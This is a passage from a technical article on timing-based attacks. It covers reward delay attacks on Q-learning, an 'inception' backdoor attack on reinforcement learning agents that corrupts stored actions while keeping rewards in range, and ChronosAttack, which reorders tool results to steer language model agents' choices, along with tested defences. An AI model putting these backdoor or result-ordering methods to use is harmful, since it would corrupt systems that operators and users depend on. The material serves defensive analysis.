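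The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, a long period of observation, and a Q-function that the agent learned before the attack. Because of the last assumption, they don't cover most reward delay attacks, which corrupt the Q-function while the agent is learning it. In the two-state example with a one-step lag and random play, the learner fits the false data by valuing every action at 5. The average reward is 0.5 and the discounted future value is 4.5, so the average of $d$ is exactly zero even though the agent has learned nothing useful.

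The test might do better if the attack began after training. Suppose the agent in that example already has the correct values, 10 and 9, when the lag begins. While it plays only good actions, nothing looks wrong. When it tries a bad action, it receives the previous step's 1, so $d$ is $9 - 1 - 9 = -1$. An agent could detect this if it kept a fixed copy of its old Q-function and continued to explore. If it kept updating the copy, the evidence would gradually disappear.

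### Rewards that stay within the normal range

Research on backdoors illustrates a separate weakness of value checks. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then takes an action the attacker chose. Earlier attacks created backdoors by inserting very large rewards and penalties during training. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where the researchers' normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, two of these attacks used values as high as 6 and as low as −5.

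Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a range check would catch these values, and that many learning programs already clip rewards to a narrow range. When they forced the two earlier attacks to stay within the normal range, both became much weaker in most of the seven test environments. In a cyber-defence task and a driving task, neither succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time. But in Breakout both still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, so limiting reward size isn't a complete defence even against these older attacks.

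The new "inception" attack keeps every reward within the normal range. It also alters the agent's stored experience so that the recorded action sometimes differs from the one the agent took. The agent then associates the attacker's action with good results that another action produced. At the higher of two attack rates, the backdoor worked 100 per cent of the time in five environments, 93 per cent in the cyber-defence task and 62 per cent in the driving task. The attacker altered between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the time steps, depending on the environment, and the agents still performed their normal tasks about as well as under the earlier attacks.

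A reward delay attacker can't write to the learner's memory. But Rathbun and colleagues' result shows that labelling only the reward isn't enough when an attacker can edit stored data, because the reward may belong to the right step while the recorded action is false. Signing the states, action and reward together as soon as the transition is complete would expose later changes if the attacker didn't have the signing key. Rathbun and colleagues did not test this defence.

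### A fixed order for language model agents

Timing can also affect systems that are not learning. Moafi and Vashagh (2026), in *ChronosAttack*, studied language model agents that call several tools at once, such as searches or databases, and read each result as it arrives. The attacker can delay the results but can't change them.

In one task, the agent chose between three tree-planting programmes after reading reports on equity, heat, tree survival and cost. The model Qwen3 never chose the programme that the equity report favoured when that report came first, but chose it in all 30 trials when the report came last. The same change had no effect on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, but an attacker who first tried all 24 possible orders found one that raised the rate at which Terra chose the target programme from 0 to 60 per cent. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best order raised that rate from 37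 to 100 per cent.

Moafi and Vashagh tested four defences, all of which prevented the attacker from choosing the order in which the model read the results. For each defence, the table lists a model that chose the attacker's target more often than it did with no attack and no defence.

| Defence | Model | Target chosen normally | Target chosen with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all results, then show them in a fixed order | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37% | 60% |
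| Show them in a new random order each time | Qwen3 | 0% | 40% |
| Take a majority vote over all 24 orders | Qwen3 | 0% | 70% |
| Summarise each result separately, then decide from the summaries | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 3% |

The fixed order removed the attacker's control but seems to have favoured the attacker's option anyway. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the percentages correspond to 11 and 18 trials out of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. The order may also not be the cause, because the defence used the natural order and the main change was that Gemini read the reports together instead of one at a time. The results for Qwen3 are much clearer. About half of the possible orders lead it to the attacker's target, so an order chosen at random often will too.

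Separate summaries worked best and needed only five or six model calls per decision, compared with 24 for the vote. They also changed some of Gemini's choices when there was no attack. None of the tasks had a correct answer, so the experiments don't show whether those choices became better or worse. Moafi and Vashagh replayed the results in different orders instead of delaying real tools, and they studied single decisions, with no training.

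A language model has to read the reports in some order, and any order may affect its choice. A DQN learner doesn't have this problem, because it draws its saved transitions at random.
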